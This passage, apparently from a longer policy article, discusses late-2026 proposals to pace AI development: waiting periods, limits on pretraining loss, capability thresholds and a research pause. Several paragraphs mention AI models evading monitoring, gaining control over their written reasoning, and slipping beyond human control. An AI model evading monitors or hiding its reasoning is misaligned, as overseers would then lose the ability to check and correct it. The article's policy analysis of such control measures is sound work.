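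Lifland's group estimated how far each waiting period would push back two milestones if companies applied it to every improvement in their models:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They still suggest that a waiting period is much more effective than delaying a single training run. A two-week wait would gain more time than the six-week delay. Even the longest wait in the table would fall well short of the extra year or two in Amodei's argument, unless the agency extended it considerably.

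### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on how good models may become. Companies might, for example, have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring before passing the first limit. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 alongside the proposal. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

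One way to steer AI development without understanding the models is to stop training before loss falls to an agreed level. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new abilities when loss, also called log-perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and companies may not be testing for them. But loss falls predictably, so developers can tell in advance when training will reach that range and agree to stop first. This limit would still work if AI systems took over most of the research.

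Comparing companies takes some care, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the losses per token are

$$\frac{1200}{1200}=1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1200}{1500}=0.8$$

A loss limit of 0.9 per token would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct. For example, companies could measure loss per character on an agreed text, though they would also have to ensure that nobody had trained on it.

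Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. Under a limit on loss, GPT-4.5 would have counted as more advanced than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 because it had a lower loss, but it scored only 137 on the index, against o3's 149.

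Kaplan also warns that companies could change a model's loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy but thinks most other plausible metrics would be easier to cheat on. An outside evaluator with access to the training process might catch the cruder tricks.

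Kaplan still worries that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A limit could make models either easier or harder to monitor. It might slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but more reinforcement learning might give models more control over what they write, as happened during Astra's training.

According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close some of the loopholes, but it would also give companies more to disagree about, because all three are harder to measure than loss.

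Eight days after Pachocki's article, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a broader principle. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits, each requiring safeguards before companies could go further. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The plan would tie the pace of AI to human understanding more closely than Pachocki's measure does, but it doesn't specify how to compare the two.

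### Too little or too much

Lifland thinks all these plans allow too little time. In his view, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping with the research. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

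Lifland and Stein-Perlman favour a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A limit on finished models lets companies keep discovering better training methods. Stein-Perlman fears that China would eventually steal those methods, and that the slowdown would then end abruptly. A cap on research computing would slow the discoveries. It would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it. With an exemption, inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from other AI research, which is the problem Nielsen raised.

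Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that delay would deprive people of the technology's benefits, and that companies can make the risks very small if they choose well. He wants the United States to seek agreements with China, but puts less weight on them than Lifland does. Much of their dispute is about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year is enough, American companies might manage it without China's cooperation, but if it takes ten, they almost certainly can't.

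Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025, a year before the pacing plans, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that advocating regulation gets the company accused of this. It would be reasonable to suspect the same of the pacing plans, because a company already at the frontier gains if the law makes it harder for others to catch up, and large companies can most easily afford mandatory tests and resident inspectors.

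Parts of Amodei's November plan don't fit that explanation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the rules to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions would expose Anthropic to extra costs. A plan that serves a company's interests can still reduce risk, so lawmakers need to judge it by its effects.

Regulation could entrench techniques as well as companies. If a law defined its limits in terms of pretraining loss, or its safety tests in terms of written reasoning, a company with a very different and perhaps safer architecture might have no way to comply. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by following Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, for example by having the limits expire unless an agency renews them.
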